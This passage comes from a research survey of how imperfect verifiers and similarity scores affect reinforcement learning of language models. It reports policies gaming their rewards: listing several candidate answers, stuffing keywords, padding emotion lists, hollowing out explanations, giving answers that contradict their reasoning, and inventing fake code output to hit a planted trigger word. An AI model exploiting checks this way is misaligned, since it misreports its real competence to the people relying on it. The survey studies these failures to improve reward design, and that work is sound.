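This *mean-field* equation follows the average update and ignores the random variation from sampling a small group. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. If $J$ is above 0, their share falls toward zero, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If $J$ is 0, their share stays the same on average, and if $J$ is below 0, it rises toward 100%.

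Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming problems by randomly flipping the verdicts of unit tests. They trained Qwen2.5-3B five times in each setting. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. After training, it solved 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% with $J = 0.7$, 13.4% with $J = 0$, and 0.16% with $J = -0.1$.

In the runs at $J = 0.3$, the policy reached 16.0% when the verifier made only false negatives and 14.6% when it made only false positives. The formula predicts this order. At the starting accuracy, a verifier with only false negatives keeps 52% of the signal a perfect verifier would give, while one with only false positives keeps 23%. For weak policies, rejecting correct answers therefore does less harm than accepting wrong ones. The order reverses once a policy is nearly always right, but these runs stopped far short of that.

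### Where the model stops holding

According to the equation, any verifier with $J$ above 0 eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. The experiment doesn't confirm this, because it ended after two passes through the data, when all the noisy runs were still less accurate than the clean one. If the amount of training is fixed, a verifier that slows learning produces a worse model.

A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, makes the loss of accuracy permanent. Accuracy settles where the reward's pull towards correct answers balances the penalty's pull back towards the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that a smaller positive $J$ moves this balance closer to the starting model, so longer training would not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi report a study with a fixed budget and a KL penalty in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points,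 depending on the model. Training in that study also omitted clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

The effect of reward errors depends partly on the model, and $J$ doesn't capture this. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on a share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics test with 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. Flipping adds false positives as well as false negatives, so the collapse is weak evidence about the effect of rejecting correct answers alone.

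Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that rescaling the reward to correct for known error rates has no effect in GRPO. With a recall of 0.47, for example, the correction would raise the reward for an accepted answer from 1 to 1/0.47, or 2.13, but GRPO removes this change of scale when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

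One of their alternatives skips that step and gives each answer a fixed weight, $\rho^-$ if the rule accepts it and $\rho^- - 1$ if the rule rejects it. With a recall of 0.47, $\rho^-$ is 0.53, so the weights are +0.53 and −0.47. A correct answer then gets 0.47 × 0.53 − 0.53 × 0.47 = 0 on average, and an incorrect one gets −0.47. The mistaken rejections therefore cancel out, and the policy learns from its wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections of Cai and colleagues improved on the plain rule by 1.2 to 2.8 points in tests with real verifiers.

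These calculations assume the same error rates for every question and answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true of real verifiers, whose errors can depend on what the answer contains.

### When the rejections follow a pattern

Egashira and colleagues call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if it also depends on the question or the wording. A rule that rejects every answer in degrees when the reference is in radians makes a systematic error, and a policy can learn to avoid that error.

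Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question about an angle. Four are wrong, two are correct in radians and two are correct in degrees. The rule accepts only the answers in radians. GRPO gives each of these an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six −0.58, so it penalizes the correct answers in degrees as much as the wrong ones. After enough updates, the policy writes only in radians, and the rule accepts all its correct answers. The rejections have slowed training but need not have reduced accuracy. Egashira and colleagues saw this delay when their verifier rejected a common piece of formula notation.

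Gupta and Joshi report that in a more extreme version of their experiment, the verifier rejected correct answers written in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. The arithmetic may still be right, but a user who reads only English can't read the answers, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure that loss.

For free text, the rule accepts the wording of the reference answer. The policy can't reliably predict this wording, but it can learn the general style of the answer key. If the key consists of short textbook phrases, answers with qualifications or explanations will match it less often under exact match, so the policy will learn to leave out the qualifications and explanations. This might make its answers less useful without making them wrong. None of the experiments so far measures this effect.

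The policy also can't adapt when the rule rejects every correct answer the policy might plausibly give to a question. An average recall of 0.47 could mean that the rule accepts about half of the correct answers to each question, or that it accepts all of them on 47% of questions and none on the rest. In the second case, $J$ is 1 on some questions and 0 on others, and the policy learns nothing directly from the questions where it is 0, however long it trains. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that real rules fall between the two. Across eight answers to the same question, a rule's failures had a correlation of 0.53, although the difficulty of the question may explain part of this. They also report that accuracy levels off when false negatives cover a whole domain.

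Question-level rejection could explain why the DeepScaleR gap in the experiment by Huang and colleagues did not close. The rule's recall there was about 94%. If the correct answers it rejected were concentrated on certain kinds of question, the policy trained with the rule would never catch up on those. Random errors would have slowed learning only slightly at that recall, and a KL penalty can't be the reason because Huang and colleagues trained without one. This remains a conjecture because the recall figure comes from another model's answers.

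Leaving such questions out of the training data is a poor solution. Xu and colleagues also used the rule to train a policy on 5,000 DeepScaleR problems whose answers are easy to check. It scored 53.01% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.64% for the policy trained with the same rule on problems where the rule often fails. Even with many false negatives, the policy learned more about hard-to-check questions by training on them.

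### Can rejection make a policy worse?

If a rule never accepts a wrong answer, $J$ equals its recall, which can't be negative. No matter how many correct answers such a rule rejects at random, the model predicts slow learning, lower final accuracy or no learning at all, but not the decline that Su and colleagues measured on multi-subject questions. In the general-science run of Huang and colleagues, the policy still gained five points from a rule that misses more than half of the correct answers, which fits the prediction.

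Systematic rejection could do more harm, because an update on one question changes how the policy answers others. If the rule keeps penalising correct explanations in law, the policy may also stop explaining its answers in medicine, even where explaining helped it reach the right answer. That could lower accuracy, but it is hard to see why the loss would cancel most of the earlier gain. The controlled experiments with systematic false negatives found delays and plateaus instead.

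Low recall is more dangerous when the rule also accepts a few wrong answers. A containment rule, for example, can reject paraphrases of a reference but accept rambling answers that include it. Suppose it accepts 3% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then $J = 0.03 - 0.05 = -0.02$, and training favours the wrong answers. The effect would be weak, but it could add up over thousands of updates. With the same false positive rate, a rule with 90% recall would still have a $J$ of 0.85. Su and colleagues report neither error rate for their rule. Grading a sample of accepted and rejected answers at each training size would give both rates and show whether $J$ fell below zero.

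## Answers that satisfy the rule without doing the task

A policy can exploit a false positive if the error depends on an answer feature that the policy can learn to produce, such as a phrase, a format or the number of guesses. Gupta and Joshi call this feature the *trigger* and add that the policy must produce it often enough for training to reinforce it.

### From accident to habit

Suppose a medical exam asks for the most likely diagnosis, and the rule rewards any answer that contains the reference diagnosis. The policy's best guess is right 30% of the time, and its five best guesses include the right disease 70% of the time. Most of its answers name one disease, but occasionally it lists all five.

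In a group of four answers containing one list and three single guesses, the list gets an average reward of 0.7 and each single guess 0.3. If the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others, the list has an average advantage of +0.4 and each single guess −0.13, so lists become more common. Once the other three answers are lists, a single guess has an average advantage of −0.4, and the policy stops giving single guesses. It then learns nothing more about which of the five diseases is correct, because a list that names all five gets the same reward whichever one it is.

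*Keyword stuffing* works in a similar way on rules that count words. For the question about the price of grain, the string "reduced, increased, unchanged, supply, demand" contains all four keywords but explains nothing. A containment rule requires the reference words in order, so the policy has to list whole candidate answers to satisfy it.

In these examples the rule accepts a bad answer. A rule can also score the answer correctly but ignore something else that matters, such as the explanation. Gupta and Joshi note that the distinction between these two problems depends on what the designer wants to reward. If the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive. Better matching can fix the first problem but not the second, because the rule doesn't check the explanation.

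### Long lists of emotions

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, encountered listing on a task with short free-text answers. The policy receives a video clip and names the emotions of the person shown, using any words. The rule merges different forms of a word, then synonyms, and then related emotions, using an *emotion wheel*, a chart that groups specific emotions under broad ones. It compares the merged labels with those of human annotators. The reward is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the answer's labels that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's labels that are in the answer).

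Policies trained on this reward produced long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the merging step, which counts "happy" and "joyful" as one label. Extra synonyms therefore do not lower the score, and each additional word is another chance of a match.

Adding words for different emotions lowers precision but can still raise the expected score. Suppose a person is clearly happy and also either surprised or afraid, with equal probability, and the wheel treats all three as distinct emotions. A policy that names happiness and guesses one of the other two scores 1 if the guess is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, or 0.75 on average. Naming all three gives a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so the score is always 0.8.

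Lian and colleagues tried three length penalties, each of which multiplies the reward by a factor. If the answer has $n$ emotion words and the reference has $m$, the factor is 1 as long as $n \le m$. For longer answers it is one of the following:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{n-m+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

For a six-word answer and a three-word reference, the factors are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61. $P_3$ is meant to be the mildest, but if the reference is one word, it reduces the reward for any longer answer to zero.

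| Penalty | Test score, one run | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | not reported |
| $P_1$ | 67.60 | 67.74 |
| $P_2$ | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| $P_3$ | 68.05 | 68.00 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, and each lowered the score by less than one point. Lian and colleagues prefer $P_2$ and $P_3$, because the strict $P_1$ made the reward deteriorate during training. An earlier model trained without reinforcement learning scored 62.52, so most of the improvement did not depend on long lists.

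The test can't measure how the lists harm users, because it uses the same formula as the unpenalised reward. Lian and colleagues mention slower output and poorer readability as drawbacks. Some harm may also show up in four sentiment tests, which only require labelling a feeling as positive or negative. The policy trained with $P_3$ scored 0.2 to 1.9 points below the earlier model on these tests. Lian and colleagues suggest this is partly because it gave detailed emotion words where a simple label would do.

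### Right labels with poor explanations

The other kind of failure appears in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta that trained models to decide whether a post or an account breaks a platform's written guidelines. The model reasons through the guidelines and ends with a verdict of true or false, and the rule checks whether the verdict matches the label on file. Performance soon stopped improving, while the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some ended up with almost no content.

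A yes-or-no verdict is easy to get right by luck. If half of the cases break the guidelines, a policy that never consults the guidelines still earns the reward half the time. Lucky guesses don't explain why the explanations got shorter, though, since the reward doesn't depend on their length. One possible cause is a bias in how GRPO's updates treat answers of different lengths, which Liu and colleagues tried to reduce by changing the normalisation. They don't establish that the short explanations caused the ceiling.

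As the explanations shrank, the model also looked more truthful than it was. An automatic judge found fewer factual errors as training went on, mainly because the explanations contained fewer statements that could be wrong. Models that had first learned from example explanations kept a tidy structure but made more factual errors. They justified the verdict with plausible reasons that the guidelines did not support, which a human reviewer might find harder to spot than a missing explanation.

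*CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang et al., 2025) measured the same effect on multiple-choice questions from Chinese judicial exams. The rule rewarded the policy only when it selected exactly the right options. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, checked whether the reasoning supported the selection. During training, the share of answers that contradicted their own reasoning rose from 7% to 31%. In some of these, the reasoning supported several options but the final answer included only some of them, and in others the final answer named a different option from the one the reasoning supported.

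| Legal questions | Correct answers | Correct and consistent with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 28.5% |
| After training with the answer-only reward | 58.5% | 45.0% |

The policy clearly learned something from the reward, since correct answers with matching reasoning rose by 16.5 points, but this accounts for only a little over half of the 29.2-point gain in accuracy. The rest came from correct answers whose reasoning did not match them. The exact shares are uncertain because DeepSeek-V3's verdicts correlated only moderately (0.61) with a human annotator's.

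### Rewarding the appearance of consistency

Lin and colleagues then added a penalty for answers that contradict their own reasoning. Their main method uses a small language model to identify which options the reasoning supports. They also tried using regular expressions (fixed text patterns) instead, which takes less compute. With the patterns, accuracy on the validation questions dropped by 11.4%, and results on other tasks hardly improved. The policy wrote shorter answers in a fixed format that matched the patterns.

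Lin and colleagues do not specify whether the 11.4% drop is relative or in percentage points. It is probably in points, like the improvements they report in per cent. They don't name the baseline either. If it is the version with the language model, which averaged 61.3% across law and medicine, the patterns left the policy at about 50%. The untrained model scored 39.4%, so the policy would still have improved, but only about half as much as with the language model.

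A pattern can still be useful for a short time. The main method starts with a similar reward, which uses regular expressions to encourage the policy to discuss one option at a time. Lin and colleagues drop this requirement after about 15 steps on 500 questions. When they left the phase out, the answers became much shorter and more superficial. The policy seems to have learned a useful layout from the pattern before it had time to optimise for the layout alone.

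*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the emotion study, tested two rewards that never compare the answer with the reference. One scored agreement between the emotion words in the reasoning and those in the answer, so a policy can earn the full reward by using the same wrong words in both. Used alone, this reward lowered the test score from 62.52 to 57.55. The other scored correct format and, used alone, lowered the test score to 59.22.

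### Planting errors in a perfect verifier

The studies discussed so far lack a perfect verifier, so they can't isolate the effect of one type of error. Egashira and colleagues were able to do this in arithmetic experiments by adding one type of error at a time to the verifier. Some versions of the verifier accepted any wrong answer that contained a certain word, and others accepted answers close to the correct number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new questions after 500 training steps.

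| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

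Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind when training ended. The planted false positives did more lasting damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the policy soon learned to produce them. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer earned a reward, so there was almost no difference in reward between answers for the policy to learn from.

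When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with that word and still did the calculations, mostly correctly. Qwen3-1.7B got at least one of 16 attempts right on 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% for a model trained without verifier errors. The policy could still find the answer, but the reward did not train it to do so reliably.

With the word "python", the policy instead wrote something that looked like a Python program and invented its output, because it could not run the code. Every such answer earned the full reward, while an honest attempt with a small mistake earned nothing, so training taught the policy to abandon arithmetic. It produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on only 4.0% of questions.

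To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$. Let $S_t$ be the set of sampled answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ the group-relative advantage that a perfect verifier would give answer $y$. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means answers with the trigger are correct more often than other answers to the same question. The researchers computed this for three-word phrases in the untrained model's answers and did a separate training run for each of about 60 phrases. Four of them show the pattern.

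| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases appear in ordinary correct working, such as "add 740 to the result", so rewarding them causes a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeatedly copying the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" has almost the same conditional advantage but did no harm, because the policy stopped using it.

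This last result is surprising because an answer with the trigger never scores below the group's mean. The policy probably got good at arithmetic before it could pick up "let me verify", since correct answers earn the same reward and were about three times as common as the phrase before training. "Reason step by" started out twice as common, and the policy picked it up first.

A loophole harms training only if the policy can trigger it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", the word that earned the false reward, and learned as if the loophole did not exist. A loophole for answers of a certain length was hard to hit reliably and mostly delayed learning. The effect also depends on how consistently the loophole is rewarded. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely,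 and at 50% the policy ignored the loophole.

A verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training with it will turn out. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted approximations by allowing errors on only one side of the correct number. The verifier then made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies ended up worse, apparently because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. Ranking the two verifiers by $J$ would have put the one that produced worse policies first.

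In the milder cases, using a perfect verifier on one step in ten meant that progress was delayed instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on half the steps, and even then the policy usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct work.

The main pattern held in three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but every trigger was planted and the task was always arithmetic. False positives that arise naturally can be harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tasks with incomplete tests, where false positives raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on other tests unchanged and did not become more common over 800 steps.

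### Could listing explain the fall under containment?

When Su and colleagues trained a model on multi-subject exam questions with a rule that checked whether the response contained the reference answer, accuracy fell almost back to the level of the untrained model. A plausible cause is that the model learned to list several candidate answers, which the rule would accept but the evaluator would not.

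The rule's many false negatives would make it easier for listing to earn more reward than honest answers. Suppose the policy is right on 25% of the questions, and the rule recognises 30% of its correct answers. Honest answers then earn a reward 7.5% of the time, so a list that includes the reference on 10% of questions does better. If accuracy and recognition were both 60%, as they might be in school mathematics, a list would have to include the reference more than 36% of the time to do better. The recognition rates are invented, since Su and colleagues do not report them, but a gap like this would help explain why accuracy fell earlier on the multi-subject questions.

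A strong objection, however, is that listing would earn reward mainly on questions with short answers. A list can easily include the right disease or the right year, but it is very unlikely to include "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding" word for word. The policy would list answers on other questions only if it carried the habit over from these, which is possible, but nobody has shown it here.

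The closest documented parallel comes from logic puzzles. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which models must find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the answer produces the correct labels. Models trained with verifiable rewards often listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

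Inspecting the policy's answers would settle the question. A program could measure the share of accepted answers that also contain one of the wrong options removed from the ExamQA questions. If this share rises steeply from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the policy is learning to list options. A human reader would still need to check a sample, because a good explanation may mention a wrong option to rule it out.

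The same sample would also show whether correct answers were only missing from the last line or the text had become garbled, a sign that training had broken down. If listing is common, a further run could apply the containment rule only to a short final answer.

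## Similarity scores as rewards

A yes-or-no rule gives zero to both a nearly right answer and a completely wrong one. Similarity rewards are meant to give partial credit. Suppose the reference answer to a history question is "Franklin D. Roosevelt", and the policy writes "Franklin Roosevelt", "Roosevelt", "Theodore Roosevelt" and "FDR". Exact match rejects all four, so the policy learns nothing from the question. *Token F1*, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference, gives them 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Training now favours "Franklin Roosevelt", which is correct, but the equally correct "FDR" scores lower than "Theodore Roosevelt", who was a different president.

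### The premise behind partial credit

Partial credit helps only if, among the answers that the policy actually writes, the more similar one is usually the better one. A short calculation makes this precise. Let $s(y)$ be the similarity of answer $y$ to the reference, $q(y)$ its quality and $\pi(y)$ its probability. Suppose a small update of size $\eta$ changes each probability in proportion to how far the answer's score lies from the mean score $\bar{s}$:

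$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\big]$$

The average quality of the policy's answers then changes by

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)\,q(y) - \sum_y \pi(y)\,q(y) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(s, q)$$

Quality rises if the policy's answers with higher similarity scores also tend to be better (a positive covariance), and falls if they tend to be worse. Real updates follow this rule less exactly, because they clip and rescale, and a change to one answer affects others.

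If the four Roosevelt answers are equally likely and "Roosevelt" alone counts as wrong because it is ambiguous, the covariance is −0.0125, so partial credit pushes slightly in the wrong direction. If the policy writes a wrong name with no shared words instead of "FDR", the covariance is +0.094. The same measure on the same question can therefore help one policy and harm another. It can also stop helping during training, once the policy's answers differ mainly in wording.

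### What the other measures add

Token F1 and Jaccard overlap rank the answers to a question in the same order when no word occurs twice in either text. In that case, F1 equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard score, so F1 gives higher numbers but rises whenever $J$ does.

*BLEU*, a measure from machine translation, also compares sequences of words:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c \le r\end{cases}$$

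Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and the weights $w_n$ are usually equal. A sequence counts no more often than it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching phrase does not raise the score. Because the sequences preserve word order, the reversed answer about grain prices, which had a perfect Jaccard score, shares only one of its four word pairs with the reference.

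The factor BP penalizes answers shorter than the reference, where $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ is the length of the reference. If an answer consists of the first 25 words of a 50-word reference, every sequence matches, but the penalty reduces its score to 0.37. If an answer contains the whole reference and 50 unrelated words, its score is about 0.49 because about half of its sequences don't match. BLEU therefore rewards answers about as long as the reference. It can also use several references and credit a phrase that occurs in any of them.

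*BERTScore* compares meanings instead of spellings. It uses a small language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. A synonym can therefore get nearly full credit. However, two sentences that differ only in "raises" and "lowers" also score high, because most of their words are identical and the remaining two appear in similar contexts.

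Like the simpler rules, none of these measures takes the question into account.

### Earlier attempts in translation and summarisation

Researchers used BLEU as a reward to train translation systems long before the term RLVR existed. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *BLEUBERI* that this training was often unstable and that output quality often fell. One response, the MIXER algorithm, combined the BLEU reward with imitation of reference texts.

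Summarisation researchers also used a similarity score, ROUGE, as a reward for a time. In 2017 Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher trained a summariser on ROUGE-L alone. It had higher ROUGE-L scores than their other models, but human readers found its summaries the least readable. Combining the reward with ordinary next-word training restored readability. By 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI were training summarisers on a reward model learned from people's choices between summaries. Rewards of that kind largely replaced ROUGE in training, and ROUGE was then used mainly to evaluate finished systems.

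### Jaccard on exam questions

Su and colleagues compared Jaccard with their containment rule on 30,000 questions from each of their two collections, using three training algorithms. The table shows the percentage of test answers that the evaluator judged correct.

| Algorithm | Multi-subject, containment | Multi-subject, Jaccard | Mathematics, containment | Mathematics, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
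| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 20.3 | 57.2 | 41.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.0 | 21.4 | 56.5 | 46.2 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 16.6 | 58.5 | 44.6 |

Jaccard did worse in all six comparisons. In mathematics the gap was 10 to 16 points, far too large to be explained by variation between runs. One Jaccard run ended below the untrained model's 43.4%. On the multi-subject questions, all three Jaccard runs ended below the 23.1% scored by a model trained only to imitate the reference answers.

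Su and colleagues suggest that redundant words lower the reward for correct answers. A correct answer can even score lower than a wrong one. Suppose the reference has three words, and the policy works through the problem in 100 different words that include all three. Its Jaccard score is 3/100, or 0.03. A wrong three-word answer that shares one word with the reference scores 1/5, or 0.2. The containment rule would give the correct answer 1 and the wrong answer 0.

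The simplest way to raise such a reward is to leave out the reasoning. The mathematics results fit this explanation. Imitating the reference answers without reasoning gave 45.7%, and the Jaccard runs ended between 41.7% and 46.2%. This is still a conjecture, because the paper does not report how long the trained policies' answers were.

Despite this failure, graded rewards can improve accuracy. When Su and colleagues used their learned verifier's probability of a correct answer instead of its yes-or-no verdict, multi-subject accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.2% with REINFORCE and from 28.1% to 30.0% with RLOO, and hardly changed with REINFORCE++. The problem was what Jaccard similarity measured. They suggest comparing sentence embeddings, which represent whole passages as single vectors, but a page of working might still look unlike a three-word reference.

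### Scoring only the final answer

Developers of search agents avoid the problem of redundant words by having the policy put its answer between markers and scoring only that part. The answers are names, dates and short phrases. The table combines results from two 2026 studies that report the average percentage of exact matches on the same seven question-answering tests. All the policies learned to search Wikipedia before answering.

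| Reward | 0.8B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.1 | 29.7 | 42.2 |
| Token F1 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 39.1 |
| Token F1 with an addition | 30.7 | 32.1 | 42.9 |

The first column comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, where the addition is a minimum reward of 0.1 for a well-formed answer. Each figure is the mean of three runs, using the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%. The model trained with the exact-match reward scored lowest in all three runs, even though the test also used exact match. If the choice of reward made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 27.

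The paper's proposed explanation is that a small model rarely produces an exact match. When none of the five answers in a group matches, exact match scores them all zero, while F1 usually gives them different scores. The experiment did not record how often this happened. Slow learning may also explain part of the gap. The policy trained on exact match, the only one run to step 310, improved from 24.9% to 31.8%. That put it ahead of the policy trained on the minimum reward (30.9%) but still behind the one trained on plain F1 (35.2%).

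F1 seems to have helped mostly by rewarding the policy for finishing, rather than by teaching it to get closer to the truth, since plausible answers sometimes share a word with the reference. On questions that need several searches, 22.8% of attempts by the policies trained on exact match ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum reward. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match policies were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the minimum reward. This accuracy comparison is rough because the policies finished on different sets of questions.

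At larger sizes, plain F1 did worse than exact match. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the 3B and 7B models with PPO, an algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group mean. The policy trained on F1 gradually stopped giving answers, so its overall score collapsed even though its accuracy on the questions it did answer was fairly stable. Training on F1 gave worse results even when the test metric was also F1, with the 7B model scoring 47.1, against 49.6 when trained on exact match.

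They fixed the collapse by subtracting 0.1 if the policy did not search and another 0.1 if it did not answer:

$$R = \mathrm{F1} - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

With these penalties, F1 overtook exact match at both sizes. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing and wrong answers both earning zero, which gave the policy no reason to attempt a difficult question. But the same is true of exact match, which did not collapse. They did not test exact match with the penalties, so the comparison does not show that partial credit caused F1's final lead. The 0.8B model kept answering under plain F1, without the penalties. It is still unclear what triggers the collapse.

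Short answers also suit similarity rewards in medicine. Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7B model to answer questions about medical images. It first learned from questions with fixed options and then from open ones, whose reference answers average about five tokens. For the open questions they combined three measures:

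$$R_{\mathrm{open}} = 0.35\,(\mathrm{BLEU}_1 + \mathrm{ROUGE}_1) + 0.3\,\mathrm{BERTScore}$$

$\mathrm{BLEU}_1$ and $\mathrm{ROUGE}_1$ count only single words. The reward also included a format term with a weight of 0.2. Scores on open questions rose sharply, from 40.2 to 65.7 on one dataset, but they combine the same three measures as the reward. The policy learned to match the references, and a doctor might judge the improvement to be smaller.

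A separate test in the study gives better evidence that the reward needs references that fit their questions. Some references did not fit, such as those for "How was the image taken?", which had the answer "CT" in some cases and "axial" in others. No measure of word overlap can score "CT" as a good match for "axial". Rui and colleagues had a larger model rewrite such question-answer pairs. When they trained on open and fixed-option questions together, the rewriting raised accuracy on fixed-option questions, which does not depend on word overlap, from 73.6% to 77.5% on the datasets used in training and from 51.8% to 53.0% on others.

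### Long answers, with two kinds of judge

Answers of a paragraph or more can be right in many more ways, so overlap with one reference is a weaker measure of quality. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 29,500 prompts from three collections. ELI5 contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, Alpaca contains instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and LongForm pairs web documents with instructions written to fit them.

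They trained copies of two models that could already follow instructions, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, each on one of four rewards. Three were ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a general reward model that scores an answer without a reference. The fourth was *PrefBERT*, a small 150-million-parameter network trained on 19,000 rated answers, which takes the reference and the answer together and predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that a person would give. GPT-4 then scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors scored a sample from the 3-billion-parameter models without knowing which model had written each answer.

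| Training reward | GPT-4 score, 1.5B | GPT-4 score, 3B | Human score, 3B | Words per answer, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

The language-model judges and the human raters disagree most about the general reward model, probably because of answer length. That reward rose with answer length, and by step 60 the policy was writing up to the 1,024-token limit. Language-model judges tend to prefer long answers, but the human raters found the policy's answers wordy and still incomplete.

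The disagreement about ROUGE-L and BERTScore probably arises because the human scores are too imprecise. Length cannot explain it, since those models' answers were only about a dozen words shorter than the starting model's. The human scores cover only 150 prompts, and chance could easily produce differences of 0.10 and 0.02. The models' order also depends on how the scores are averaged. The sample has 50 prompts from each of three collections, and a plain average of the collections' scores gives 3.27 for the starting model, 3.20 for ROUGE-L and 3.18 for BERTScore, which reverses the order. (The same calculation gives PrefBERT 3.55. Its published overall score of 3.36 is lower than its score on each collection, so it is probably a mistake.) GPT-4 scored more than 3,300 prompts, enough to detect a small decline. Overlap rewards probably did the 3B model little good and perhaps slight harm.

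The share of the 1.5B model's answers that GPT-4 scored 4 or higher fell from 38.9% to 8.8% with ROUGE-L as the reward and to 6.5% with BERTScore. No human rated these answers, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to a length bias in GPT-4's scoring.

Li and colleagues think the reward signal was too weak. During training of the 3B models, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by 0.25, and the models gave generic answers. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, they defined each technology instead. But a weak signal should leave a model roughly unchanged, so something must have pushed the 1.5B model towards worse answers. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so small differences in reward can still produce large updates.

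Poor references are a likely cause of the decline. With ROUGE-L as the reward, the model's score fell by 0.95 on ELI5, where the references are casual forum posts, but by 0.40 on Alpaca and 0.28 on LongForm. BERTScore shows the same pattern. Models trained to imitate the references directly also did badly on ELI5, scoring about 2.2. A model that learns to resemble careless answers will get worse even if the similarity measure works perfectly. PrefBERT used the same references and raised the 1.5B model's ELI5 score from 3.61 to 4.10, so a scorer trained on human ratings can apparently make better use of a poor reference.

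### Why BLEU worked in another experiment

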